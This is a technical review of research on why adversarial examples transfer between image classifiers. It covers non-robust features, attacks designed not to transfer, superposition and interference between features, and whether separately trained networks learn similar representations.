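In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) showed that an attack with an L2 budget of ε reduces a linear feature's correlation with the label by ε/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the images along the feature's direction. Suppose two features each have a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and ε is 0.5. If σ is 5 for the first feature, its correlation under attack is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If σ is 0.2 for the second, the result is 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, so that feature is non-robust. Tanay and Griffin described decision boundaries that tilt along low-variance directions like the second one, and they attributed the tilt to overfitting. In Ilyas and colleagues' account, such directions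 carry real information about the label.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else was informative:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class and ran 100 steps of targeted PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5, so that the ResNet-50 would predict that class.
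3. They labelled the altered image with the target class.
4. They trained a new network on the altered images only, and tested it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

They chose the targets in two ways, at random and by a fixed rule. The rule moved every class to the next one in the list, so all birds got the label "cat" and all deer got the label "dog". The table gives the new network's accuracy in percent. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and fish.

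| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. If the perturbations had exploited only a quirk of the first ResNet-50, the new network would have learned a pattern that real photographs don't contain, and it would have done no better than guessing on the test set. The perturbation toward "cat" must therefore have included something that real photographs of cats also have.

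The fixed rule gives lower scores but better evidence. The visible content of the training images predicts the new labels perfectly, because everything that looks like a bird has the label "cat". A network that learned from visible content would label real birds as cats and get almost every test image wrong. The new network gave the true class for 43.7% of the test images and the shifted class for only 16.2%, so it relied more on the perturbations than on the visible content.

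With random targets, the network may instead be learning from small changes that the attack makes to robust features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, illustrate this with a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can move by 0.1. Random labels are initially uncorrelated with this feature. The attack then raises it by 0.1 on every image labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 on every image labelled "dog". A network can learn this small correlation and apply it to real cats, where the feature is ten times stronger. This cannot happen with fixed targets, because a cat labelled "dog" still has a value of 0.9, so a network that learned from the feature would label real cats as dogs.

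Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect with ten features taken from a robust linear classifier. A linear model limited to these features reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set after training with random targets, and 6.81% with fixed ones. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 score for random targets is 63.3%. Robust features therefore account for at least a quarter of that network's accuracy above chance. With fixed targets, the linear model scored below the 10% expected by chance, so robust features do not explain the network's 43.7% accuracy in that case.

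Eric Wallace, another participant in the 2019 exchange, suggested that the new network was in effect copying the old one, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second cannot be copying the first one's weights. If it copies the first one's features, those features must work on real photographs, which is what they had claimed. This seems right, but it limits the result to the features that one ResNet-50 happened to use, since those are what the altered images pass on. The experiment provides no evidence about other predictive patterns that the ResNet-50 ignored.

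*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) explains the same result geometrically, by how a decision boundary bends around the training images, without relying on non-robust features.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) have since repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtaining 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeated the random-target version on five collections of medical images and also found useful non-robust features. Because the targets were random, robust features may explain part of that result. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which non-robust features mislead ordinary networks, so these features can do harm even without an attacker. Robustly trained networks do better on those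 images.

### From shared features to transfer

If non-robust features cause transfer, an architecture that readily learns a ResNet-50's non-robust features should also be easy to fool with adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the altered images with fixed targets and measured each one's accuracy on real test images. They also attacked ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures with examples made on the ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from the altered images were also fooled more often. Targeted attacks showed the same pattern.

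The test has only five data points and one source model. Similarity to the ResNet-50 could explain both results, since a similar network might learn more easily from the ResNet-50's perturbations and also share its other weaknesses. Because all five architectures trained on the same data, something about the architectures must have determined how much each one learned of the available features.

### Attacks that do not transfer

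In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) agreed that PGD usually finds features but showed that attackers can also find adversarial examples that don't rely on them. A step that makes a dog look more like a plane to one network may also make the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Other networks will have learned that blue suggests a plane, so the change affects them too. Nakkiran designed an attack to avoid such changes.

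The attack uses the source model f and ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀, all of them ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For an image with true class y and target class t, it minimizes

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes the source model toward the target class. The second keeps the other ten networks on the true class, so the attack avoids changes that would affect them. Nakkiran then tested the examples on a new ResNet-18 and repeated the training experiment with fixed targets. All figures in the table are percentages. The L∞ budget is 8/255, and the L2 budget is 2.5, five times that of Ilyas and colleagues.

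| Attack | Success on source | Success on new network | Accuracy after training, true labels | Accuracy after training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's attack fooled the source model almost as often as PGD did, but its examples almost never transferred. A network trained on them also failed to learn the true classes, because a perturbation toward "cat" that has nothing in common with real cats cannot help a network recognize them. The visible content is the only remaining pattern that predicts the labels, so the network learns to label birds as cats. Its high accuracy on the shifted labels shows this.

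The network trained on images from the ordinary L∞ attack predicted the shifted class more often than the true one. Ilyas and colleagues found the reverse with their smaller L2 perturbations, so their finding that networks rely more on non-robust features than on visible ones may depend on the attack.

Nakkiran also noted that the original experiment implies a way to sabotage training. Suppose an attacker adds the perturbation toward "cat" to every training image of a bird and keeps the label "bird". The network learns to associate the cat pattern with birds and classifies real cats as birds. By symmetry with the original result, doing this for every class would make the network give the shifted label about 43.7% of the time, even though every training label is correct.

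Nakkiran's last example is a dataset with no brittle patterns. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel. One label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels withstands any L∞ perturbation of up to 0.9. Yet when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image.

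The wrong labels make the network vulnerable to adversarial examples. To fit them, it has to classify some white images as black, although these differ from the other white images only in their noise, so its output must change steeply over tiny distances. The same network was robust after one pass through the data, before it had memorized the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can come from bugs, but they claim that fixing such bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also think Nakkiran's experiment strengthens the link between features and transfer, because the attack that removed transfer also removed everything a new network could learn from. When they added his altered images to their comparison of the five architectures, the new point fell on the same trend line.

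This answer is a little too strong. Nakkiran's second term removes any change that the ten other networks respond to, for whatever reason. If ResNet-18s shared a flaw that had nothing to do with real photographs, the attack would avoid that too. The experiment shows that models learn nothing about the true classes from examples that don't transfer, but it doesn't show that everything that transfers is a useful feature.

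Crawford and colleagues estimated how often ordinary attacks produce bugs like Nakkiran's. For each ResNet-50 they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starts. They measured how much an attack changed the average output of these four, and divided by the typical difference in output between unaltered images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the attack barely changed the output, and a score of 1 means it changed the output as much as a real change of class would. The table shows the percentage of successful adversarial examples with low scores on CIFAR-10.

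| L∞ budget | Score below 0.01 | Score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23.1 | 64.3 |
| 3/255 | 14.3 | 39.6 |
| 5/255 | 0.3 | 14.5 |
| 8/255 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

At the usual budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack also affected the other four networks. The smallest perturbations more often exploited something peculiar to one network. The two kinds of example also behaved differently when Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the images slightly. Ordinary PGD examples, made with a budget of 16/255, kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and usually returned to the true class.

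A change in training can nearly eliminate one kind of adversarial example and leave the other. Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimization, which favors weights that can be changed slightly without raising the loss much, cut the share of examples scoring below 0.01 at the smallest budget from 23.1% to 0.5%. But the average L2 perturbation needed to change the features that the networks shared stayed at 0.38. The comparison networks and the source model were all ResNet-50s trained with the same procedure, so the score can't be used to determine whether those shared features come from the data or from a flaw common to ResNet-50s.

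### When two models make the same mistake

If an adversarial example contains features of a particular wrong class, different models should tend to predict that class. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues tested this in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021), using Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes. They used only images that every model classified correctly before the attack. When an example fooled the receiving model, that model usually gave the same wrong answer as the source model. The more often examples transferred between two models, the more often both models made the same mistake, with a correlation above 0.99.

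Models could make the same mistakes simply because some wrong classes are easier to confuse with the correct one than others. Results from a second dataset, which contains aircraft photographs in 100 classes, help to rule this out. Waseda and colleagues chose target classes at random, so a model that simply chose the most similar aircraft would rarely choose the target. When attacks generated on a ResNet-18 fooled a VGG-16, the VGG-16 chose the target class in 6.0% to 9.8% of cases, depending on the attack, compared with 1% by chance.

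Models also made different mistakes on the same adversarial examples, even when they shared an architecture and initial weights. On STL-10, two such models assigned about 20% of the examples from a one-step targeted attack to different wrong classes. Larger perturbations increased the number of identical mistakes but did not reduce the number of different ones.

Waseda and colleagues suggest that one image can contain non-robust features of two classes, and that models weight them differently. To test this, they altered each image so that one model would classify it as class A and another as class B, which worked for more than 90% of the CIFAR-10 and STL-10 images. They then trained new networks on the altered images, using either the A labels or the B labels. The table gives the new networks' accuracy, in percent, on real CIFAR-10 test images when the training images were designed to fool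 a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16.

| Labels used for training | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Class that the ResNet-18 saw | 51.3 | 53.9 |
| Class that the VGG-16 saw | 10.2 | 71.0 |

Waseda and colleagues conclude that the images contained useful features of both classes, since every score was above chance. But with the second set of labels, the ResNet-18 scored 10.2%, hardly above the 10% that guessing gives. It apparently learned nothing from those images, while the VGG-16 learned a great deal. The ResNet-18's score may be due to one failed training run, because on STL-10 the same two architectures learned about equally well from the second set. If it is not, one architecture can easily learn a feature in the data that another misses entirely.

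They also predicted that an attack on several models at once would favour the features those models share. Of 5,000 targeted attacks on a ResNet-18, 4,586 changed its answer. The attacks led a VGG-16 to the target class 426 times and to another wrong class 250 times. When the attacks also had to fool a DenseNet-121, only 3,012 changed the ResNet-18's answer, but the VGG-16 gave the target class 842 times and another wrong class 216 times. The share of the VGG-16's mistakes that matched the target rose from 63% to 80%. Adding the DenseNet-121 made the attack less effective on the ResNet-18 but better at transferring to the VGG-16, as we would expect if the attack had to give up features that only the ResNet-18 used.

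### Features that other training methods ignore

All of these networks learned by predicting labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn in other ways, and tried three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal outputs for two altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images.

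Li and colleagues attacked a label-trained network to build a training set containing only its non-robust features, and built a second set containing the features of a robustly trained network. They trained a new network on each set with each method, then fitted a linear classifier to its internal outputs to measure how well these predicted the class. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on the original images, so a score of 1 means no accuracy was lost. The table gives the scores for Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

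| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one way of learning, much like the meaningless marks an attacker can plant in a training set to trigger a chosen answer.

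Their transfer tests are consistent with this. The training method affected transfer much more than the architecture did. Adversarial examples transferred well among three label-trained networks with different architectures (a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-V3), but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s.

The features may still be real despite this result. By Ilyas and colleagues' definition, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and Li and colleagues confirm that networks can learn to classify real images from these features. A network trained without labels is less likely to learn a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them. But the result is evidence against the idea that the data alone explain transfer, because networks with the same architecture, trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, had largely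 different weaknesses.

### Why separate models would learn the same features

Ilyas and colleagues state only briefly that, because non-robust features belong to the data distribution, separate classifiers "are likely to utilize similar non-robust features". Their explanation of transfer depends on this claim, but a learner may not use every feature available in the data. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already pointed out that transfer need not occur if models learn very different features.

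If every network used every useful feature, networks trained on the same data would share the same non-robust features. In Ilyas and colleagues' mathematical framework, training makes a classifier use every useful feature. Real networks are more selective. Shah and colleagues' networks, for example, ignored 49 perfectly predictive features and used a simpler one instead. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 equally useful non-robust features and each network picks 50 at random. Two networks would share 2.5 features on average. An attack that reversed all 50 of the first network's features would therefore leave about 95% of the second network's features unchanged, and it would rarely transfer.

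Networks do not reliably learn the most useful features. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was noisy and the others were perfectly predictive, so that preference must have come from an inductive bias. This counts against one defense of the step, which is that some features are more useful than others and all networks learn the best ones, so they need no shared bias to learn the same features.

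Nakkiran's objection to the definition of a non-robust feature leads to the same conclusion. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust twin that agrees with it on all the data. For the black and white squares, let f be +1 for a mostly white image and −1 for a mostly black one. Let the twin equal f if every pixel is within 0.1 of pure black or pure white, and −f otherwise. The noise never exceeds 0.1, so the twin equals f on every image in the distribution and is just as useful. But some of an image's 3,072 pixel values are almost certainly within 0.01 of that limit, so a perturbation of 0.01 pushes them past it and flips the twin's sign.

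The squares therefore technically have a useful non-robust feature, although nothing in the data is brittle. The twin is to f what Goodman's "grue" is to "green", and we dismiss it because no sensible learner would choose it. Nakkiran argues that the definition depends heavily on the family of classifiers we consider, so a dataset's non-robust features are defined only once we specify what kind of learner will use it.

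Goh found a related flaw. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a brittle, useless one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though neither part is both. In the linear example above, one feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the label and a σ of 5. An equal mix of that feature and an unrelated one with no correlation with the label and a σ of 0.2 has a correlation of about 0.35, which falls to about −1.4 under attack.

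Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition allows such mixtures but say that their experiment rules them out. With fixed targets, the attack would reverse only the useless part of a mixture, so a network trained on the result would learn to link the useful part with the wrong label. The features that raised accuracy to 43.7% must therefore be brittle and useful in themselves. This answers Goh's objection, but the experiment identifies features by training a network and seeing what it learns. It therefore finds non-robust features that suit that kind of network, and the result depends partly on the learner's inductive bias.

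Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this. They say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples come purely from the dataset, and they allow that some of the relevant features may be learnable only by certain architectures. Their best evidence for the role of data is an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues kept the learner the same but altered the CIFAR-10 training images to retain only the features that a robustly trained network used. An ordinary network trained on these images was 21.85% accurate under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5, compared with 0% for one trained on the original images. The fragility that ordinary training produces therefore depends on the dataset, and a shared bias would explain little without suitable patterns in the data.

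Crawford and colleagues repeated this experiment with L∞ attacks and found that the gain in robustness disappeared as the attack budget grew. At a budget of 3/255, the network trained on the altered images was 42.2% accurate, compared with 3.7% for an ordinarily trained network. At 8/255 its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while the robustly trained network that supplied the features still reached 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 also changed the predictions of other networks trained on the same altered images, so the vulnerability was not specific to one network. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, even though the images were supposed to contain only robust ones. In their view, features depend on how the learner processes the input as well as on the dataset.

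It is also uncertain how much the features of two ordinary networks overlap. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer and colleagues, 2021) proposes that non-robust features are less universal than robust ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of the input different classifiers were most sensitive to under attack, and found almost no similarity between ordinary classifiers. Plain PGD examples also transferred only weakly between them. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that any two models are likely to learn similar non-robust features, although a stronger attack might have found more similarity.

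The data account must therefore also explain why different models tend to learn the same patterns from the data. Simplicity bias is one possible reason. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the training objective is another, since networks trained with labels had common weaknesses that networks trained without labels did not share.

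## The view that models arrange their internal features in similar ways

A network has to store the patterns it learns from data in a limited number of internal dimensions. If there are more patterns than dimensions, some patterns overlap, and an attacker can exploit the overlaps. Networks that arrange their patterns in the same way should therefore have the same weaknesses. This explanation comes from interpretability research, which studies how networks represent information internally, and most of the experiments on it date from 2025 and 2026.

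### Superposition and interference

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, h, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Interpretability researchers often assume that each feature, such as fur or wheels, has its own direction in this space. If feature i has the direction vᵢ, of length 1, and the strength aᵢ in a particular image, then h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. Later layers can estimate the strength of feature j by projecting h onto its direction:

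vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over every i other than j

The sum is interference from the other features. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but an m-dimensional space has only m such directions. Superposition means storing more than m features by using directions that are not all at right angles.

The problem can occur in just two dimensions. Suppose feature 1 points east and feature 2 points north. No direction is perpendicular to both, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of them, for example by pointing northeast. If an image contains features 1 and 2 at a strength of 0.5 each and does not contain feature 3, the readouts for features 1 and 2 are 0.5, but the readout for feature 3 is higher, at 0.71, even though it is absent.

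The overlap between features rarely causes trouble on ordinary images, because each image contains only a few of the features a network can store. An attacker can slightly raise many features at once, in a combination that natural images never contain. If 100 features each have a dot product of 0.1 with some target feature, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the target's readout by 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, with features in place of pixels.

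*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced the link between superposition and adversarial examples. In the small networks it describes, vulnerability closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. The paper suggests only tentatively that superposition might also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes vulnerability to adversarial examples. Their toy network compresses 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. The network stores more features when each one is absent from most inputs. Across 30 networks trained on inputs with different degrees of sparsity, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial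 training made networks less vulnerable and reduced the number of features they stored.

Nobody can set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis estimated it in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's values from a few features in a long learned list. Reconstruction is harder when features overlap. The reconstructions were more accurate for robustly trained networks than for an ordinary one. In the ordinary network's last stage, PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many features as unaltered images did.

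These results fit the theory, but the ResNet evidence has another possible explanation. Adversarial training may reduce a network's use of non-robust features, leaving it with fewer features to store. Superposition would then fall along with vulnerability without being its cause. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but accept that they cannot measure how much it contributes in real networks. Their experiments did not test transfer.

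### A task with a known best attack

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarial examples transfer between networks simple enough that the best attack can be calculated. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero, divided into one block per class. The correct label is the class whose block has the largest sum. After any attack, the researchers can add up the blocks to check whether the true class has changed, and no such check exists for photographs.

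Each network compresses the input x into m numbers, h = Wx, and gives each class c the score w_c·h, where w_c is the class's readout direction. There are more than m classes, so the readout directions have to overlap. The networks still classify more than 95% of inputs correctly.

Suppose an attacker wants to turn an input of class s into one that the network labels t. A perturbation δ changes h by Wδ, so it changes the gap between the two scores by

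(w_t − w_s)·Wδ = δ·Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

Among perturbations of a given L2 length, the one along Wᵀ(w_t − w_s) raises the gap most. It changes each input i in proportion to vᵢ·(w_t − w_s), where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that input.

In the two-dimensional picture, suppose classes 1, 2 and 3 point east, north and northeast, with one input each. To move from class 1 to class 2, the attacker lowers the first input and raises the second by the same amount. Class 3's direction is at right angles to this move, so the attacker leaves its input unchanged. If class 3 pointed southeast instead, the attacker should lower its input by 1.41 times as much as the first. Although class 3 is neither the true class nor the target, its input matters because evidence for it interferes with both.

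PGD does not use this formula, yet it found nearly the same perturbations. The cosine of the angle between the two perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions it averaged zero.

Stevinson and colleagues then gave the network as many dimensions as classes. It learned to store the classes at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget they tried. An attacker could change the network's answer only by giving another block the largest sum, which also changes the true class. With two dimensions, increasing the number of classes from four to eight cut accuracy under attack from 75.8% to 11.1%. In this task, the weakness comes from compression, since a network with enough dimensions has no adversarial examples on the same kind of data.

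### Rotated networks and shared attacks

Now take a second network with the same arrangement of features, but turned to face another way. Multiplying every storage direction and every readout direction by an orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection, for which QᵀQ is the identity) gives such a network. Its best attack is

(QW)ᵀ(Qw_t − Qw_s) = WᵀQᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

This is also the best attack on the original network. Rotation changes all the internal values but preserves the lengths of features and the angles between them, which are all the attack depends on.

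The proof does not establish whether separately trained networks will arrive at the same arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues expected this to depend on the data, because training should push a network to keep classes from interfering if their inputs are often active together. They trained networks on three kinds of data. In the first, all the inputs were independent. In the second, the classes came in pairs whose inputs were active together. In the third, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together.

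For each kind of data, the researchers compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random initialization. For each network, they made a table of the cosines between class directions, for six classes in two dimensions. A pair's similarity score is the correlation between its two tables. Larger networks gave the same ranking.

| Correlations in the data | Similarity of arrangement | Transfer rate (%) |
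|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5 |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 33 |
| Ring | 0.92 | 98 |

All these networks had the same architecture and training procedure, and so the same inductive bias. When the data did not determine how the networks arranged their features, they rarely shared a weakness, so a common bias was not enough for transfer in this setting. The bias still mattered, because the data could determine the arrangement only through the networks' tendency to keep certain classes apart.

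It is less clear how much the internal arrangement adds to the explanation. The networks are linear, and they store and read out each class along nearly the same direction. A table of the dot products between these directions therefore almost completely describes the function the network computes. Two networks with matching tables give nearly the same answer to every input, so an attack on one has to work on the other. The experiment shows that correlations in the data can lead separate networks to compute nearly the same function, even on inputs unlike those they trained on.

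### Interference in vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with a bottleneck of m numbers just before the ten class scores. They used the readout directions to predict how an attack from class s to class t should affect the score of each class c, with the formula w_c·(w_t − w_s). They then used the gradients of the scores to estimate how much each successful perturbation pushed toward each class. One attack that changed the model's prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The table gives the correlation between prediction and estimate, leaving out the source and target classes, whose scores an attack changes by design. The attacks had an L∞ budget of 2/255.

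| Bottleneck dimensions | Correlation | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 13.8 |

The two-dimensional bottleneck partly explains the high correlation at the top, because it makes all ten scores weighted sums of the same two numbers. Raising one score therefore changes most of the others in a fixed pattern. But the correlation also rose without a bottleneck, from 0.14 to 0.79, when stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6.

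The last column of the table is harder for the theory to explain. Widening the bottleneck to ten dimensions removed most of the interference between classes, but the network remained almost as easy to fool. In the toy networks, by contrast, attacks stopped working once every class had its own dimension. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images did improve, from 50.2% to 77.2%, so Stevinson and colleagues rule out a general lack of capacity as the cause. Features in earlier layers may still interfere with one another, or the weakness may have a different source. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

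They measured transfer rates in the toy networks. For the vision transformers, they measured how well the arrangement of classes matched across random starts, and found correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, ended up close together each time. The agreement disappeared when they started from a transformer pretrained on millions of other images. That network learned CIFAR-10 almost perfectly and spaced the classes evenly, in an order that varied with the random start. If transfer depends on a shared arrangement of classes, adversarial examples should transfer less well between these pretrained networks, which would be a useful test of the theory.

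### Changes to the input and changes inside the network

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, that separately trained networks differ so much internally that an attack on the internal values of one seldom works on another. They compare data-space attacks, which change the input, with representation-space attacks, which change the values inside the network.

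Their theory uses two networks that compute the same function. The first is f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H internal values and w contains the final weights. The second has internal values Q⁻¹φ(x) and final weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any perturbation of the input changes both outputs by the same amount. If an attacker instead adds δ to the internal values, the first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ, which are usually different. For example, the second network might hold the same values in a different order, so adding to the first value on its list alters a different quantity.

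The change that does the most damage to the first network lies along w, and the share of that damage that carries over to the second network is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. When Q is a random rotation, this cosine is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is about √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of internal values. For H = 512, the average size is 3.5%, and the chance that 20% or more of the damage carries over in either direction is below one in 10,000.

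To test this on images, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a universal perturbation toward one chosen wrong label. Perturbations of the pixels worked almost as well on new networks as on the source networks used to make them. Perturbations of the internal values also fooled the source networks but seldom transferred, regardless of their size or the number of source networks. The exceptions were mostly at the first layer, where the networks may not yet have diverged much.

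Targeted attacks usually transfer less well than the pixel perturbations did here. The networks' shared architecture and the perturbation budgets probably both helped. The smallest budget was 0.25, which is far above the usual 8/255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

The two papers are compatible, because networks can share an arrangement of features but orient it differently. Copying a change directly from one network's internal values to another's does not account for this difference, so the change can fail to transfer. A perturbed image can still transfer, because each network's own layers convert it into that network's orientation. The failure of internal changes to transfer therefore shows that the networks orient their features differently, but does not show that they arrange them differently.

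Gupta and colleagues' theory also implies that attacks can transfer between networks that arrange their features differently. Q can stretch the internal space as well as rotate it, which changes the angles between features, but input attacks still transfer perfectly because the function is the same. Attacks transfer because the networks have similar functions, and a similar arrangement of features is one way for that to happen.

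Their language-model experiments are consistent with this view. Models that the researchers had fine-tuned from the same starting model had nearly identical internal values, and internal changes did transfer between them. Independently developed models had almost unrelated values, with average cosines below 0.05. Yet some pairs of these models scored as high as 0.99 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that ranges from 0 to 1. CKA ignores rotation and compares how two models relate a set of inputs to one another.

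If internal similarity matters for transfer, it should help to predict transfer rates. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) offers at best weak support for this view. Klause and Bunzel measured the CKA between many convolutional networks, and scores for pairs ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57. A decision tree predicted the success of some types of transferred attack with an accuracy above 90%, but the results varied between subsets of the data.

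### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A broader claim is that networks become more alike as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, with images and text as the shadows in the hypothesis.

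Huh and colleagues' main measure takes each item in a collection, lists its nearest neighbours in the internal space of each of two models, and calculates the share of neighbours that appear on both lists. Rotating a model's internal space does not affect the score. They compared 78 vision models with various architectures and training methods, and found that models that did well on a range of visual tasks resembled one another more than weaker models did. They also compared vision models with language models using captioned images. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

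Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons why models might represent their inputs in similar ways. Fewer representations are adequate for a model that must solve many tasks, and a larger model is more likely to find the best one. Even so, a huge network might still learn an elaborate representation unlike those of other networks. Huh and colleagues think simplicity bias prevents this by favouring the simplest fit, and they propose that the bias is stronger in larger models. This extends the shared-bias view from the function a network computes to its internal representations. They support their argument about simplicity bias with earlier work, not with an experiment that varies the bias.

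Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA tends to give larger models higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Wider layers produce more chance similarity, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that these no longer matched the images, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between CKA and language model ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between performance and similarity holds only for nearest neighbours. The CKA scores for Gupta and colleagues' language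 models come from only 100 text samples and may be inflated in the same way.

Even the nearest-neighbour result depends on the size of the collection. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images, so a picture's ten nearest neighbours could be quite unlike it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The models' groupings matched on broad categories but not on finer distinctions. Pairs of models that both used images, or both used text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Transfer between image classifiers depends only on the resemblance between vision models, so this criticism does little to weaken the relevant part of the hypothesis. The paper also cites 2026 work that used an orthogonal map to translate between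 independently trained image-and-text models, as we would expect if such models differ mainly by a rotation.

Similar architecture may explain some of the resemblance. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) covers models that predict what will happen in simulated control tasks. Representations converged during training in the models with transformer image encoders, but not in the one with a ResNet.

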